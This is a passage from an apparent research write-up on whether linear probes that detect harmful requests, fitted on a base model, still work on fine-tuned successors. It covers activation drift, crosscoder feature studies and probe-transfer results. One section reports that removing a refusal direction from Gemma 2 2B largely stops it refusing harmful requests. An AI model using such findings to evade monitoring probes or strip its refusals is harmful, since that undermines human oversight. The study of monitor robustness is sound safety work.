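In a simple example, a single weight matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns sends its output straight to a probe. Every input number is +1 or −1. Each entry of the probe's weight vector w is +0.032 or −0.032, which gives w a length of about 1.

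Suppose one of the input numbers is +1 on this text, and each of the 1,000 weights in the column that multiplies it changes by ε, upwards where the probe's corresponding weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Each change raises the probe's score by 0.032ε, so together they raise it by about 32ε.

Suppose instead that all million weights change by ε, each up or down at random. Each change still moves the score by 0.032ε, but about half raise it and half lower it. The sum of a million such steps is typically about √1,000,000 = 1,000 steps in size, so the score again moves by about 32ε. The update with 99.9% sparsity therefore moves the score about as much as the update that changes every weight.

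| Update to the matrix | Weights changed | Overall size | Spectral norm | Typical shift in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One column, aligned with the probe | 1,000 | 32ε | 32ε | 32ε |
| Every weight, at random | 1,000,000 | 1,000ε | about 63ε | about 32ε |
| Every weight, aligned with the probe and this input | 1,000,000 | 1,000ε | 1,000ε | about 32,000ε |

The overall size of an update, the square root of the summed squares of its changes, is no better a guide than the count, because the last two updates have the same overall size but differ a thousandfold in their effect. The spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch any input, distinguishes them better.

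Whether the same column change harms the probe depends on the input number. If that number is +1 on every text, every score rises by 32ε and only the threshold needs to change. If it is −1 on harmful requests and +1 on harmless ones, the gap between the classes shrinks by about 63ε.

Even the smallest bfloat16 changes to the weights can add up to a large change in a probe's score. Suppose the matrix entries are about ±0.01, a typical size for language models, so that a typical score is about 0.32. Moving such a weight to the next bfloat16 value changes it by about 0.00006. If all the changes push the score the same way, moving a sixth of the weights by one step would shift the score by 0.32, as much as its typical size. Real updates will not line up this well with a probe unrelated to the training task, but sparsity doesn't prevent such alignment.

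### Trained updates are not random

Whether real updates behave more like the column or more like the noise depends on how training produces them. Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, argue that the spectral norm is the right measure of an update because it limits the change in activations. If an update ΔW acts on an input x, then

‖ΔW x‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ × ‖x‖

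where ‖ΔW‖ is the spectral norm. *Toward a First-Principles Update Geometry for the Language-Model Head* (2026) proves that some input always attains this limit. For most inputs to a random matrix the limit is far too generous. Gradient descent is different. On a single training example, it changes each matrix by the product of two vectors, one of which is the activation that entered the matrix on that example. The update is therefore perfectly aligned with that activation, and Yang and colleagues show that the two sides of the inequality are equal. On other texts, the effect depends on how much their activations resemble it. The derivation concerns simple fully connected networks, though the paper extends the scaling argument to other architectures and optimizers.

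Each RL update may be especially concentrated. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO gradients often have a rank of only 2. The paper proposes that this happens because answers to one prompt share much of their structure, so their gradients point in similar directions, and because the advantages sum to zero, leaving only the contrast between answers. Thousands of such steps on different problems can still add up to the nearly full-rank updates that Mukherjee and colleagues found.

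The changed weights also formed stripes in the five RLVR models that Zhu and colleagues compared. In the matrices that write attention's output into the residual stream, the stripes ran along columns, as in the worked example. The maps don't show whether the changes within a stripe align with any concept direction.

A change aligned with the training task need not be aligned with a given probe's direction, w. In a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 1/64. If training moves an activation by a quarter of its length in a direction unrelated to w, the activation typically moves along w by only about 0.4% of its length. This is the best reason to expect probes to keep working after large activation changes. This reason is weaker for concepts close to what the training rewards, such as whether an answer is correct, or refusal when the reward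 comes from human preferences.

### A small GRPO run, measured both ways

*GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues, 2026) defines weight displacement as the size of the change in the weights divided by the size of the original weights, and activation shift as the same ratio for the activations on the same prompts. The paper's models, which were trained with LoRA, illustrate another weakness of counting changed weights. LoRA's update to a matrix is the product of two thin matrices, which generally changes every entry, so the sparsity is close to zero even though the update has a rank of only 8 or 16.

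One researcher, using a free cloud GPU, took both kinds of measurement on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with about half a billion weights. The researcher used GRPO to train it to evaluate arithmetic expressions from left to right, with a program checking the answers. Accuracy rose from 69% to 84% when the model gave its most likely answer, and from 50% to 89% when it sampled its answers, as it does in training.

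The researcher then ran identical correct solutions through the trained model and a frozen copy of the original, so any difference came from the weights, not the text. The weights had changed by about 0.03% on average, and by almost the same amount in every layer. The change in activations was near zero at the start of the network, grew steadily with depth, and reached about 25% at the last layer.

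The researcher tested whether any disturbance the size of the RL update would grow as it passes through the layers. The test added random noise of that size to each of the original matrices. In the deep layers, the noise moved the activations about 100 times less than RL had.

The arithmetic above makes a factor of that size plausible. This model has about 900 numbers per token and 24 layers. An update aligned with its input moves a matrix's output about √900 = 30 times as far as a random update of the same overall size. If the aligned changes in successive layers also reinforce each other, their total grows in proportion to the number of layers, while the total of random changes grows with its square root. That adds a factor of 24/√24, or about 5, and the two factors together would give about 150. Real updates are only partly aligned, so a measured factor of 100 is, if anything, on the high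 side.

The change in activations was also concentrated in a few directions. In the early and middle layers, a single direction accounted for 40% to 50% of the change, and the top five for 60% to 77%. The effect on a probe depends largely on whether texts move by similar amounts along that main direction. If they do, most of the movement belongs to the common part c, which a new threshold can correct for. If harmful and harmless requests move by different amounts, and the direction overlaps with w, the ranking can change too. The experiment didn't measure whether texts moved by similar amounts.

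It is also limited to one small model, one toy task and a single run, with no SFT run for comparison and no probe carried over from the original model. The weights were in 32-bit format, so the update was small rather than sparse. An average change of 0.03% would mostly disappear on rounding to bfloat16. How much of the 25% would remain is unknown.

### Activation change in larger and sparser models

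Other measurements also show that RL's effect grows with depth. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, followed Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through 13 checkpoints of GRPO training with a sparse autoencoder, which represents each activation as a sum of a few learned feature directions. They used the same autoencoder for all the checkpoints, so each feature's direction was fixed. Only about ten features changed substantially. The largest change in a feature's average strength was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, close to the output. About 86% of the strengthening occurred within the first 50 steps, whereas in Zhu and colleagues' run the number of changed weights was still growing between steps 240 and 1,200. This suggests that the number of changed weights can keep rising after most of the change in activations has occurred, although the two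 runs used different models.

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared a concept direction in Qwen3-0.6B with the corresponding direction in a public version of the model trained by GRPO on grade-school math. The direction was the difference in mean activations between math problems and factual questions, with 200 prompts of each kind and roughly matched lengths. The cosine between the old and new directions averaged 0.45 across the 28 layers, a rotation of about 63°, and fell to 0.17, or 80°, near the middle of the network. The two models' activations on identical prompts had a cosine of 0.99 at the first layer and 0.49 at the last. A new probe fitted on the trained model still had an AUC of 1.00.

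Nabi didn't apply the original probe to the trained model, so we don't know how much this rotation lowers the probe's AUC. Under the first section's formula for two round clouds, if the classes were 5 spreads apart, a rotation of 63° would lower the AUC from 0.9998 to about 0.95, and a rotation of 80° would lower it to about 0.73. The concept is also crude, since word counts alone distinguish the two kinds of prompt with an AUC of 0.99. Nabi didn't train the GRPO model, whose learning rate and number of steps are unknown, and didn't measure how far its weights had moved. Nabi also didn't compare this direction with unrelated ones, so we can't tell whether RL turned this concept in particular or much of the activation space. Still, if the result holds for other models, a rotation of 60° means that concept directions don't stay in place.

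The most informative comparison uses the 14B pair from the previous section, which Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained on the same math problems in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* At each layer, they found the two main directions in which the activations varied and the center of the activations along those directions. They averaged the centers over the layers and measured how far this average had moved from the base model's.

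On math, the center of the activations moved by 19.2 after SFT and 8.5 after RLVR. On other reasoning tasks, such as coding and science questions, it moved by 6.7 and 3.5. But on conversation, instruction following and similar tasks, it moved by 38.2 and 36.9. Although SFT changed about two and a half times as many weights, the activations moved about equally far on the kind of text where a harmfulness probe would mostly run.

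This measure tracks only the average position along two directions per layer, so it mostly reflects the drift that inputs have in common. It suggests that probe thresholds may need resetting after RLVR as much as after SFT, but it can't show whether probes still rank inputs in the same order. The size of the drift is also a poor guide to its effects. The average positions moved nearly the same distance after SFT and RLVR, but the average score on the same group of non-reasoning tasks fell from the base model's 45.7 to 21.1 after SFT and rose to 53.2 after RLVR.

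The training text made a bigger difference than the choice between SFT and RL. Huan and colleagues trained a second SFT model on answers that the same teacher wrote without long reasoning. Its center moved by 113.7 on the non-reasoning tasks, three times as far as that of either other model.

### Does an intact spectrum mean stable activations?

Zhu and colleagues found that RLVR barely changes the principal components of the weight matrices. This might seem a better guarantee than sparsity that concept directions stay in place, because if those components determine most of a layer's output, the activations should be stable too.

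The mathematics supports this only in part. An update with a small spectral norm can't change a matrix's singular values or its output much. But unchanged singular values don't imply a small update, because rotating the matrix's output preserves them all while turning the activations. Checking that the principal directions haven't rotated rules out this case, but not changes to the smaller components.

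Suppose a matrix multiplies one input direction by 10 and another by 0.1, and training raises the 0.1 to 1.1. The principal component stays the same, but an input along the second direction now produces an output 11 times as large, and a probe that reads a concept from that output will give very different scores. If RL favors minor directions, as Zhu and colleagues argue, concepts that the model represents weakly are most at risk of this change.

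There is some experimental evidence that protecting the principal directions steadies the activations, though it comes from SFT. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds a penalty to ordinary SFT:

λ‖Uᵀ(W − W₀)V‖²

Here W₀ is the original matrix, W the trained one, and U and V contain the output and input directions of its 768 largest components. The penalty discourages changes within that block and does not restrict the rest of the matrix. On three models with 3 to 8 billion weights, all trained on math, the penalty reduced the rotation of the principal directions. It also kept average activations closer to the starting model's than ordinary SFT did, across a range of tasks.

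The training data was the same, so the penalty is the likely cause. But it may have worked by making the whole update smaller, and the comparison is between average positions in a two-dimensional projection, not concept directions. Another method in the same comparison rescales each token's gradient by the probability the model gives that token. It often moved the activations furthest, even though it improved math scores the least on two of the three models.

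### What can be inferred from sparsity

Sparsity guarantees that a probe's scores on the same text stay identical in one situation, when every changed weight comes after the layer the probe reads, because the activations at that layer don't change. This would apply to a model whose developer had trained only its last few layers. Released models rarely meet this condition, since RL with all weights free changes weights throughout the network.

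On its own, a sparse update is at most weak evidence that the activations have moved little. Activations can drift far after a sparse update or barely move after a dense one. The spectral norm of each matrix's update would be more informative, but it wouldn't show whether the drift lies along a particular probe's direction or differs between the classes.

Measuring the drift directly is easier than inferring it from the weights. A researcher can run a few hundred unlabeled texts through both models and compute w·(h′ − h) for each, where h′ is the successor's activation. The average estimates c, and subtracting it from the new scores restores the old threshold. The spread around that average, relative to the gaps between the old scores, indicates whether the ranking is at risk. If the probe orders the texts nearly the same way on both models, it will usually rank them about as well as it did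 before. The texts should resemble those on which the probe will run, because the same training can leave activations on math nearly in place and move those on ordinary conversation several times as far.

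## When the starting model is the same, how do SFT and RL change its internal features?

The average drift of a model's activations doesn't show which concepts changed, so researchers split activations into features and check which ones a base model shares with the models trained from it. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared SFT and RL versions of the same base models, trained on the same math problems. Both versions kept most of the base model's features, but SFT added many new ones and RL added few. That difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the method can make a feature that only grew stronger look new, and the two training runs differed in more than their objective.

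### How a crosscoder compares models

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder for two or more models at once, with a single dictionary of features for all of them. Shi and colleagues' two-model version takes the activations of the original model (O) and the tuned model (T) on the same token and computes a list of feature strengths:

f = ReLU(E_O a_O + E_T a_T + b)

Here a_O and a_T are the two activations, E_O and E_T are learned matrices, b is an offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The crosscoder rebuilds each model's activation separately by multiplying each feature's strength by its direction in that model and adding up the results. So on a given token, a feature has one strength but two directions, one per model.

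Training minimises the error in both rebuilt activations plus a penalty:

β × Σ f_k × (‖d_k,O‖ + ‖d_k,T‖)

where f_k is the strength of feature k, and d_k,O and d_k,T are its directions in the two models. The penalty pushes most strengths to zero, so that a few features have to explain each token.

If only the tuned model uses a feature, its direction in the original model has nothing to rebuild and should shrink towards zero length. The normalised relative norm measures this:

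NRN = ‖d_T‖ / (‖d_O‖ + ‖d_T‖)

A feature with length 1 in the original model and 4 in the tuned one scores 0.8. Features found only in the tuned model score near 1, shared features about 0.5, and features the tuned model has lost near 0.

The score compares the lengths of the two directions but not the angle between them. A feature with direction (4, 0) in the base model and (0, 4) in the successor scores 0.5, although its direction has turned by 90°. A base-model probe's performance on the successor depends on that angle, so the probe may fail to read a feature that counts as shared.

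Two crosscoders trained separately learn unrelated dictionaries, so feature 2026 in one doesn't correspond to feature 2026 in the other. Comparing the SFT and RL models separately with the base model therefore can't show whether they share a new feature. Shi and colleagues solved this with a three-model crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for the base, SFT and RL models together. Each feature gets three scores, one per model, that add up to 1 and are again in proportion to length. For example, lengths of 1, 3 and 1 in the base, SFT and RL models give scores of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, which makes the feature mostly an SFT feature. A feature shared evenly scores one third for each model.

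### Same base, same problems

Shi and colleagues trained two base models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, on about 47,000 math problems. For RL, they used GRPO and rewarded correct final answers. For SFT, they had a stronger model, Qwen3-32B, write full reasoning traces and trained on the ones that ended in the right answer. Both runs updated all the weights and made one pass through the problems.

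The RL models ended up at least as good at math as the SFT models, and they did better on other tasks. The 4B model's score on a set of 500 math problems rose from 26.0% to 68.4% with SFT and to 77.0% with RL. Its score on SciQ, a set of science questions, fell from 78.5% to 51.8% with SFT but rose to 89.5% with RL. The 7B model's score on commonsense questions fell from 77.6% to 30.1% with SFT but only to 76.1% with RL.

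Shi and colleagues then trained crosscoders on the middle layer of each model, using 200 million tokens of reasoning traces written by DeepSeek-R1 and 200 million tokens of general text. After both kinds of training, most features scored around 0.5. After SFT, however, a substantial number scored above 0.8, some of them close to 1, and a smaller but noticeable group scored near 0, which suggests that SFT had dropped them. After RL, very few features scored near either extreme. The 7B model had more extreme features than the 4B model. The three-model crosscoder showed the same pattern, with many features belonging mostly to the SFT model and far fewer to the RL model.

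The pattern also held for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been instruction-tuned. This is a different situation, in which a developer trains a finished chat model further.

### A stronger feature can look like a new one

Shi and colleagues' crosscoder uses an L1 penalty. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found two ways this type of penalty mislabels features.

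They call the first one complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature has a strength of 1 on some token and actually contributes a vector of length 3 to the tuned model and length 1 to the base model. With a penalty weight of 2, the crosscoder learns the length d that minimises (3 − d)² + 2d for the tuned model, which is d = 2, and (1 − d)² + 2d for the base model, which is d = 0. The feature then scores 1, as if the base model didn't have it, but the true lengths would give 0.75.

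The second problem is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents one concept with different features in the two models. The penalty doesn't discourage this. It is 2 + 2 = 4 for one shared feature with length 2 in each model, and also 4 for two separate features that each have length 2 in one model and zero in the other. Minder and colleagues found pairs of "base-only" and "chat-only" features that pointed in exactly the same direction, so one concept was counted as both a loss and a gain.

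To detect these errors, they found the multiple of each supposedly chat-only feature that best fits the base model's activations, and the multiple that best fits the chat model's. If the base multiple is 0.3 and the chat multiple is 0.9, the ratio is 0.33, and the base model contains a good deal of the feature. The ratio should be close to zero for a feature that is specific to the chat model. They ran this test on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. An L1 crosscoder had labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, and most of them failed the test.

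Another type of crosscoder, BatchTopK, has no penalty on length and keeps only the strongest features across a batch of text. Most of its chat-only features passed the test, and they also mattered more to the model's behaviour. Minder and colleagues added sets of features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's later layers, and measured how close the output came to the real chat model's. Over the first nine tokens of a response, the half of the BatchTopK features with the highest relative norms closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the relative norm didn't pick out the useful features. Minder and colleagues report similar effects in models trained with RL for reasoning. More recent work also uses BatchTopK, including *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), which compares models from different families.

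Shi and colleagues used the same L1 penalty for SFT and RL, so the penalty alone can't explain why the two differ, but it probably exaggerates the difference. Shrinkage makes a moderate change in a feature's strength look like the feature appeared or disappeared, so whichever method changes strengths more will seem to add and remove more features. Some features that SFT seemed to add may be base-model features that it made several times stronger. A BatchTopK crosscoder trained on the same models would show how many.

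Even a good crosscoder misses part of the difference between two models. When Minder and colleagues added all the features, they closed 78% of the gap over the first nine tokens but only 59% over whole responses. Over whole responses, the crosscoder's reconstruction error contained at least as much information about the chat model's behaviour as the features did.

### Do RL's features keep changing?

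Shi and colleagues also saved five checkpoints of each model, one every fifth of an epoch, and trained a new crosscoder to compare each checkpoint with the base model. For each checkpoint, they listed the 50 features with the highest relative norm. The SFT lists overlapped heavily from early in training, but neighbouring RL lists had almost nothing in common until near the end, when the overlap grew.

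Shi and colleagues read this as a sign that RL keeps reorganising the model's features while SFT settles early. If they are right, a probe may not stay reliable through a much longer RL run. But they trained a separate crosscoder for each checkpoint and don't explain how they matched features between them, even though they argue for the three-model crosscoder on the grounds that features in separate dictionaries can't be matched by number.

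The low overlap could also have a simpler explanation. SFT produced many features with scores far from 0.5, and these should stay at the top of any list. RL produced hardly any, so its top 50 probably contains many features with nearly tied scores. If 500 features score between 0.55 and 0.57, tiny differences decide which 50 make the list, and a new crosscoder will produce a different 50 even if the model hasn't changed. Training two crosscoders on the same RL checkpoint with different random seeds would show how much of the turnover comes from this.

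### A small set of features that changes the answers

The RL models were trained only on math but improved on many other tasks. To find the features responsible, Shi and colleagues collected questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right. They computed feature strengths from both models' activations at the last token of each question, then scored each feature by how much stronger it was on average in the RL model. They kept only the features that, in each of five question sets, scored at least 20% as high as that set's top feature. This left 50 features for the 4B model and 16 for the 7B model.

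To test these features, they set them to zero in the RL models and counted how many of the selected questions each model now got wrong. In the base models, they set the features to a fixed high value of 3.0 and counted how many each model now got right. They had not used the last two question sets, LogiQA and PIQA, to choose the features.

| Question set | 4B RL model: answers lost | 7B RL model: answers lost | 4B base model: errors fixed | 7B base model: errors fixed |
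|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 46.2% | 21.9% | 36.3% | 12.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | 43.9% | 24.4% | 36.0% | 24.4% |
| HeadQA | 21.2% | 23.8% | 21.2% | 14.3% |
| SciQ | 14.0% | 44.4% | 38.0% | 55.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 33.3% | 20.0% | 33.3% | 40.0% |
| LogiQA | 24.5% | 24.0% | 23.3% | 24.0% |
| PIQA | 17.6% | 11.8% | 28.2% | 32.9% |

All these percentages are for the selected questions, on which the base model starts at 0% and the RL model at 100%. The interventions couldn't lower the base model's score or raise the RL model's, so almost any disturbance would move both scores in the direction the hypothesis predicts. The questions are also multiple choice. If amplifying the features only made the base model guess, it would still fix about 25% of its errors on questions with four options and 50% on PIQA, which has two. About half of the gains in the table are no larger than guessing would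 produce, including all four on the unseen question sets. The gains on SciQ and ARC-Challenge are larger and harder to explain by guessing.

Selecting questions this way also hides how much RL helped overall. On CommonsenseQA, the 7B model did slightly worse after RL, so RL broke more answers than it fixed. Shi and colleagues report no control in which they changed the same number of randomly chosen features, so the results are only suggestive evidence that RL works partly by strengthening features the base model already has. If it does, that would help steering, because the relevant directions would exist before RL begins.

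RL can also teach a model something more specific. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) studied a 3-billion-weight Qwen model that its developers had trained with RL to call external tools in a fixed format. The paper used a crosscoder that reserves part of its dictionary for each model being compared. Strengthening one of the features reserved for the RL model raised the share of prompts on which it chose the right tool by 65 percentage points (95% confidence interval 48 to 82, from 40 prompts).

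This doesn't show that RL created the feature, because the crosscoder's design forces the reserved features to have zero length in the base model. The ability wasn't confined to the reserved features either, since strengthening 38 of the shared features raised the share by 62.5 points. When Shportko and colleagues passed the base model's own activations through the crosscoders, the model named the right tool in 6.8% of cases on average, up from 0%, but never produced the required format. They suggest that part of the choice of tool lies in directions the two models share, while the format depends on narrow features specific to RL. The study has no SFT version of the model, so it can't show whether SFT on the same tool calls would have added more.

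### Outputs and internal connections

Huan and colleagues found that, on conversation, their RL model's activations had shifted about as far as those of their SFT model trained on long reasoning, but the RL model's word choices had hardly changed. The KL divergence between the RL model's next-token probabilities and the base model's was 0.084 on math problems and 0.019 on instruction following, compared with 0.372 and 0.283 for the SFT model trained on answers without long reasoning.

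They also had each trained model write a response and looked up how the base model would have ranked each token. On average, the RL model's tokens were 0.98 places lower in the base model's ranking, and the same SFT model's tokens were 10.6 places lower. In one example, where the task was to write a resignation email, the RL model changed the ranking of 14 tokens, such as "Write" and "formally". An SFT model changed 158, including many words like "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively" that suit a reasoning trace but not an email.

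So the RL model's activations shifted a lot on conversation without much effect on what it wrote. A drift common to all inputs would look like this if the later layers had adjusted to it, as in the shifted successor described in the first section. Huan and colleagues didn't test whether this had happened.

They also measured activation shifts in public models. On conversation and similar tasks, the shifts ranged from 7.5 to 5,486 for SFT models and from 0 to 65 for RL models. These models come from different base models, whose activations differ in scale, so the ranges alone are weak evidence of a difference between SFT and RL. One pair is easier to compare because both models started from Qwen3-14B-Base and trained on General-Reasoner, a question set covering many subjects. SFT shifted the activations on those tasks by 118.2 and RL by 64.8. In the math-only pair the two shifts were nearly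 equal, so the gap between SFT and RL depends a good deal on the run.

A study of the connections inside the model seems at first to point the other way. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry of LLMs*, treated each attention block and each feed-forward block as a node in a network, with a connection from every block to every later one. They estimated the importance of a connection by how much the model's loss would rise if the earlier block's output were missing from the later block's input:

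importance ≈ −(gradient of the loss at the later block's input) · (output of the earlier block)

If the gradient is (−0.2, 0.1) and the output is (3, 1), the importance is 0.5, so removing the connection would raise the loss by about 0.5. One forward and one backward pass give this estimate for every connection.

They applied it to four pairs of models with about 7 billion weights each. Each pair consisted of an SFT model and the same model after further training, which was GRPO in two pairs, PPO in one and DPO in one. They chose math questions that both models answered correctly, with answers of similar length.

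After GRPO or PPO, the average importance of a connection usually rose, and importance was spread more evenly across connections. With the longest excerpts that fit in memory, the average rose by 7%, 13% and 24% in the three pairs on one math benchmark. After DPO, the average didn't rise consistently, though importance still became more evenly spread. Zhang, Hao and colleagues attribute the difference to sampling, which fits the split between on-policy and off-policy training that the weight counts suggested.

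These results don't contradict Shi and colleagues, because a model can use more of its existing connections without gaining many new features. Zhang, Hao and colleagues call the average importance "activation intensity", which is easy to misread. It combines a block's output with a gradient and doesn't measure the size of the activations that a probe reads. They also ran each model on its own answers, so part of the difference could come from the text. Because every pair starts from an SFT model, the study shows what RL adds after SFT but not what SFT had already done to the base model.

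### What "the same data" leaves out

Shi and colleagues describe their SFT and RL models as trained on identical data, but the models shared only the math problems. The SFT model learned to reproduce thousands of pages of a teacher model's reasoning, including its phrasing and habits, while the RL model trained on its own answers. Some of the SFT model's new features may therefore represent the teacher's style. The words that Huan and colleagues' SFT model inserted into an email suggest that such a style can spread even to writing emails.

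The crosscoders' training text may have made this easier to see. Half of it was reasoning traces by DeepSeek-R1, which resemble the traces the SFT model had learned to imitate, and none of it came from the RL model. Features that appear only in text the RL model generates would have had little chance to enter the dictionary.

Shi and colleagues and Huan and colleagues also both used a higher learning rate for SFT (0.00005) than for RL (0.000001). The SFT rate was 50 times higher, so the SFT models' weights could move much further in each step. Both rates are ordinary for their method, so the comparison shows fairly well what developers would get in practice, but it is weaker evidence of what the two objectives do by themselves.

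The RL models did better on math than the SFT models, so they didn't keep their features simply by learning less. This counts in favour of Shi and colleagues' reading. The missing experiment is to train a third model with SFT on the base model's own correct answers, at a learning rate close to RL's. SFT on a model's own answers leaves most weights unchanged, as described in the section on weights. If it also adds few features, the source of the text matters more than the choice between SFT and RL.

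### Using the base model's dictionary on a chat model

A crosscoder is trained on both models, so a stricter test is to train a sparse autoencoder on the base model alone and then apply it to the successor. This usually works. In Mistral-7B and Qwen1.5-0.5B, an autoencoder trained on the base model reconstructs the chat model's activations nearly as well as one trained on the chat model itself. The exceptions are unusually large activations, which make up less than 1% of the total and occur mostly at the first token of a text. Retraining the Mistral autoencoder on 5 million tokens corrects these errors, while training a new one takes 800 million.

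An autoencoder trained on a base model doesn't always work on that model's chat version. One trained on the base version of Gemma v1 2B fails on the chat version, and the weights of these two models differ much more than those of other base and chat pairs. So reuse depends on how much the further training changes the weights.

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test on six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths in each. They measured the share of the variation in the activations that the base model's autoencoder failed to explain. Switching from ordinary web text to chat conversations raised that share by about 5 percentage points, more than the 2 or 3 points added by then switching from the base model to the chat model. The increase was very small for the Qwen models, perhaps because their pretraining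 data already contained many conversations.

The base model's features could express much of what had changed even where the two models' activations were not nearly identical. Galichin and colleagues picked out tokens on which the activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which were 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on depth. On these tokens, the autoencoder's error was only 0.3 to 0.7 times the distance between the two models' activations.

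But different features were active. Galichin and colleagues divided the number of features active in both models by the number active in either, and got ratios between 0.1 and 0.5. Their autoencoder keeps exactly 100 features per token, so a ratio of 0.1 means about 18 of the 100 were the same, and 0.5 means about 67. They call this feature drift, meaning that further training mostly changes when existing features activate and creates few new ones. The ratio somewhat overstates the change because it counts weak features as much as strong ones, and small movements in the activations can swap features near the cut-off.

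They then looked at refusal in Gemma 2 2B. For both the base and the chat model, they listed the 64 features most active on harmful requests relative to harmless ones. The two lists shared only five features. They combined the chat model's 64 features to approximate its refusal direction, and the approximation had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the real direction. Removing this approximation from the chat model's activations cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%. Adding it made the model refuse about half of a set of harmless requests. The same procedure with the base model's 64 features lowered safe responses only to about 70% and caused almost no refusals of harmless requests.

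All of these directions came from a dictionary trained without the chat model's activations. So a direction that controls refusal in the chat model can exist in the base model even if harmful requests activate a different direction there. This is less reassuring for probes than the reconstruction results are. A probe fitted on harmful and harmless requests in the base model relies on whichever features separate them in that model, and after further training other features may account for most of the separation. The probe will still rank requests correctly only if enough of the old features keep responding.

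The refusal result is hard to attribute to training alone because the chat model received its requests inside a chat template, special tokens that mark the user's and the model's turns, while the base model received plain text. Minder and colleagues found that 40% of their chat-only features activated mainly on template tokens, so some of the change may come from the template. A chat model has also usually gone through several stages of training after the base model, so feature drift in these models can't be attributed to SFT alone.

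None of these studies fitted a probe on a base model and then ran it on a model trained further from that base. Their measures can also lead to different predictions about whether such a probe would still work. For example, Gemma 2 2B keeps nearly all of its feature directions after further training but activates a largely different set of them on harmful requests.

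## Does a base-model probe still work on distilled and RL-trained successors?

A harmful-request probe fitted on a base model usually works nearly as well on a distilled or chat model trained from that base. There is much less evidence for models trained with RL alone. Many of the public RL models studied had hardly changed from their starting point, so almost any probe would have kept working on them. Results are mixed for the few that changed more.

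### One probe, eight successors

Tsatsos used four base models (Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B) and two successors of each, the reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled from that base with SFT alone and the developer's own chat model. Meta trained the Llama chat model with SFT and RLHF, so the chat group includes some RL mixed with SFT.

The probe was trained on XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that sound alarming and 200 unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words. One safe prompt is about how to kill a Python process and its unsafe counterpart is about how to kill a person, so a probe that detected only the word "kill" would score both alike.

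The prompts come in types, such as figurative language or historical events. Tsatsos paired each safe type with its unsafe counterpart to form eight groups, then trained the probe on seven and tested it on the eighth, rotating through all eight, so the probe never trained on the kind of wording it was tested on. Tsatsos also used the seven training groups to choose which layer to read. Tsatsos then ran the base model's probe unchanged on each successor at the same layer, and trained a new probe on each successor for comparison.

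| Successor | Base model's probe on the base | Transferred probe | Own probe | Rotation | AUC predicted from rotation alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° | 0.833 |
| Distilled Llama-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° | 0.886 |
| Distilled Qwen-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° | 0.889 |
| Distilled Qwen-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° | 0.932 |
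| Chat Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° | 0.856 |
| Chat Llama-8B | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° | 0.931 |
| Chat Qwen-14B | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° | 0.943 |
| Chat Qwen-32B | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° | 0.940 |

Moving the probe changed its AUC by −0.011 to +0.010 on a distilled model and by −0.006 to +0.027 on a chat model. The choice of layer made little difference. When Tsatsos repeated the test at every layer with a simple difference-of-means probe, the largest drop in AUC was 0.030.

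Reporting these changes to three decimal places overstates their precision. For the distilled Math-7B model, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 0.045 to a gain of 0.039, and the real uncertainty is greater because any two of the eight rounds share six training groups. The results rule out a collapse but not a loss of a few hundredths.

A base-model probe can keep its old accuracy on a successor and still do worse than a probe trained on that successor. In Tsatsos's results, the reused probe falls short by 0.006 to 0.033 AUC. In all eight cases, the successor's own probe also scored higher than the base model's probe had scored on the base, by 0.003 to 0.052, so harmful requests seem to become easier to detect after further training. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports something similar for truth probes on OLMo-3, a family of open models with public checkpoints from each training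 stage. At every number of training labels, probes made fewer errors on the SFT, DPO and final versions than on the base.

### What a rotation should cost

The safety direction, from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one, turned by 30° to 35° in the distilled models and 17° to 34° in the chat models. The first section's formula for two round clouds predicts how this rotation should affect a transferred probe.

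Suppose the successor's safe activations form a round Gaussian cloud with spread σ in every direction, and the unsafe ones form an identical cloud whose centre is a distance D away. An own probe reads along the line between the centres. Its scores for the two classes are then two bell curves with spread σ and centres D apart, so the separation is

d' = D/σ

To get the AUC, draw one unsafe score and one safe score at random and subtract the second from the first. The difference has an average of D and a variance of σ² + σ², so its spread is σ√2. The AUC is the probability that the difference is positive:

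AUC = Φ(D/(σ√2)) = Φ(d'/√2)

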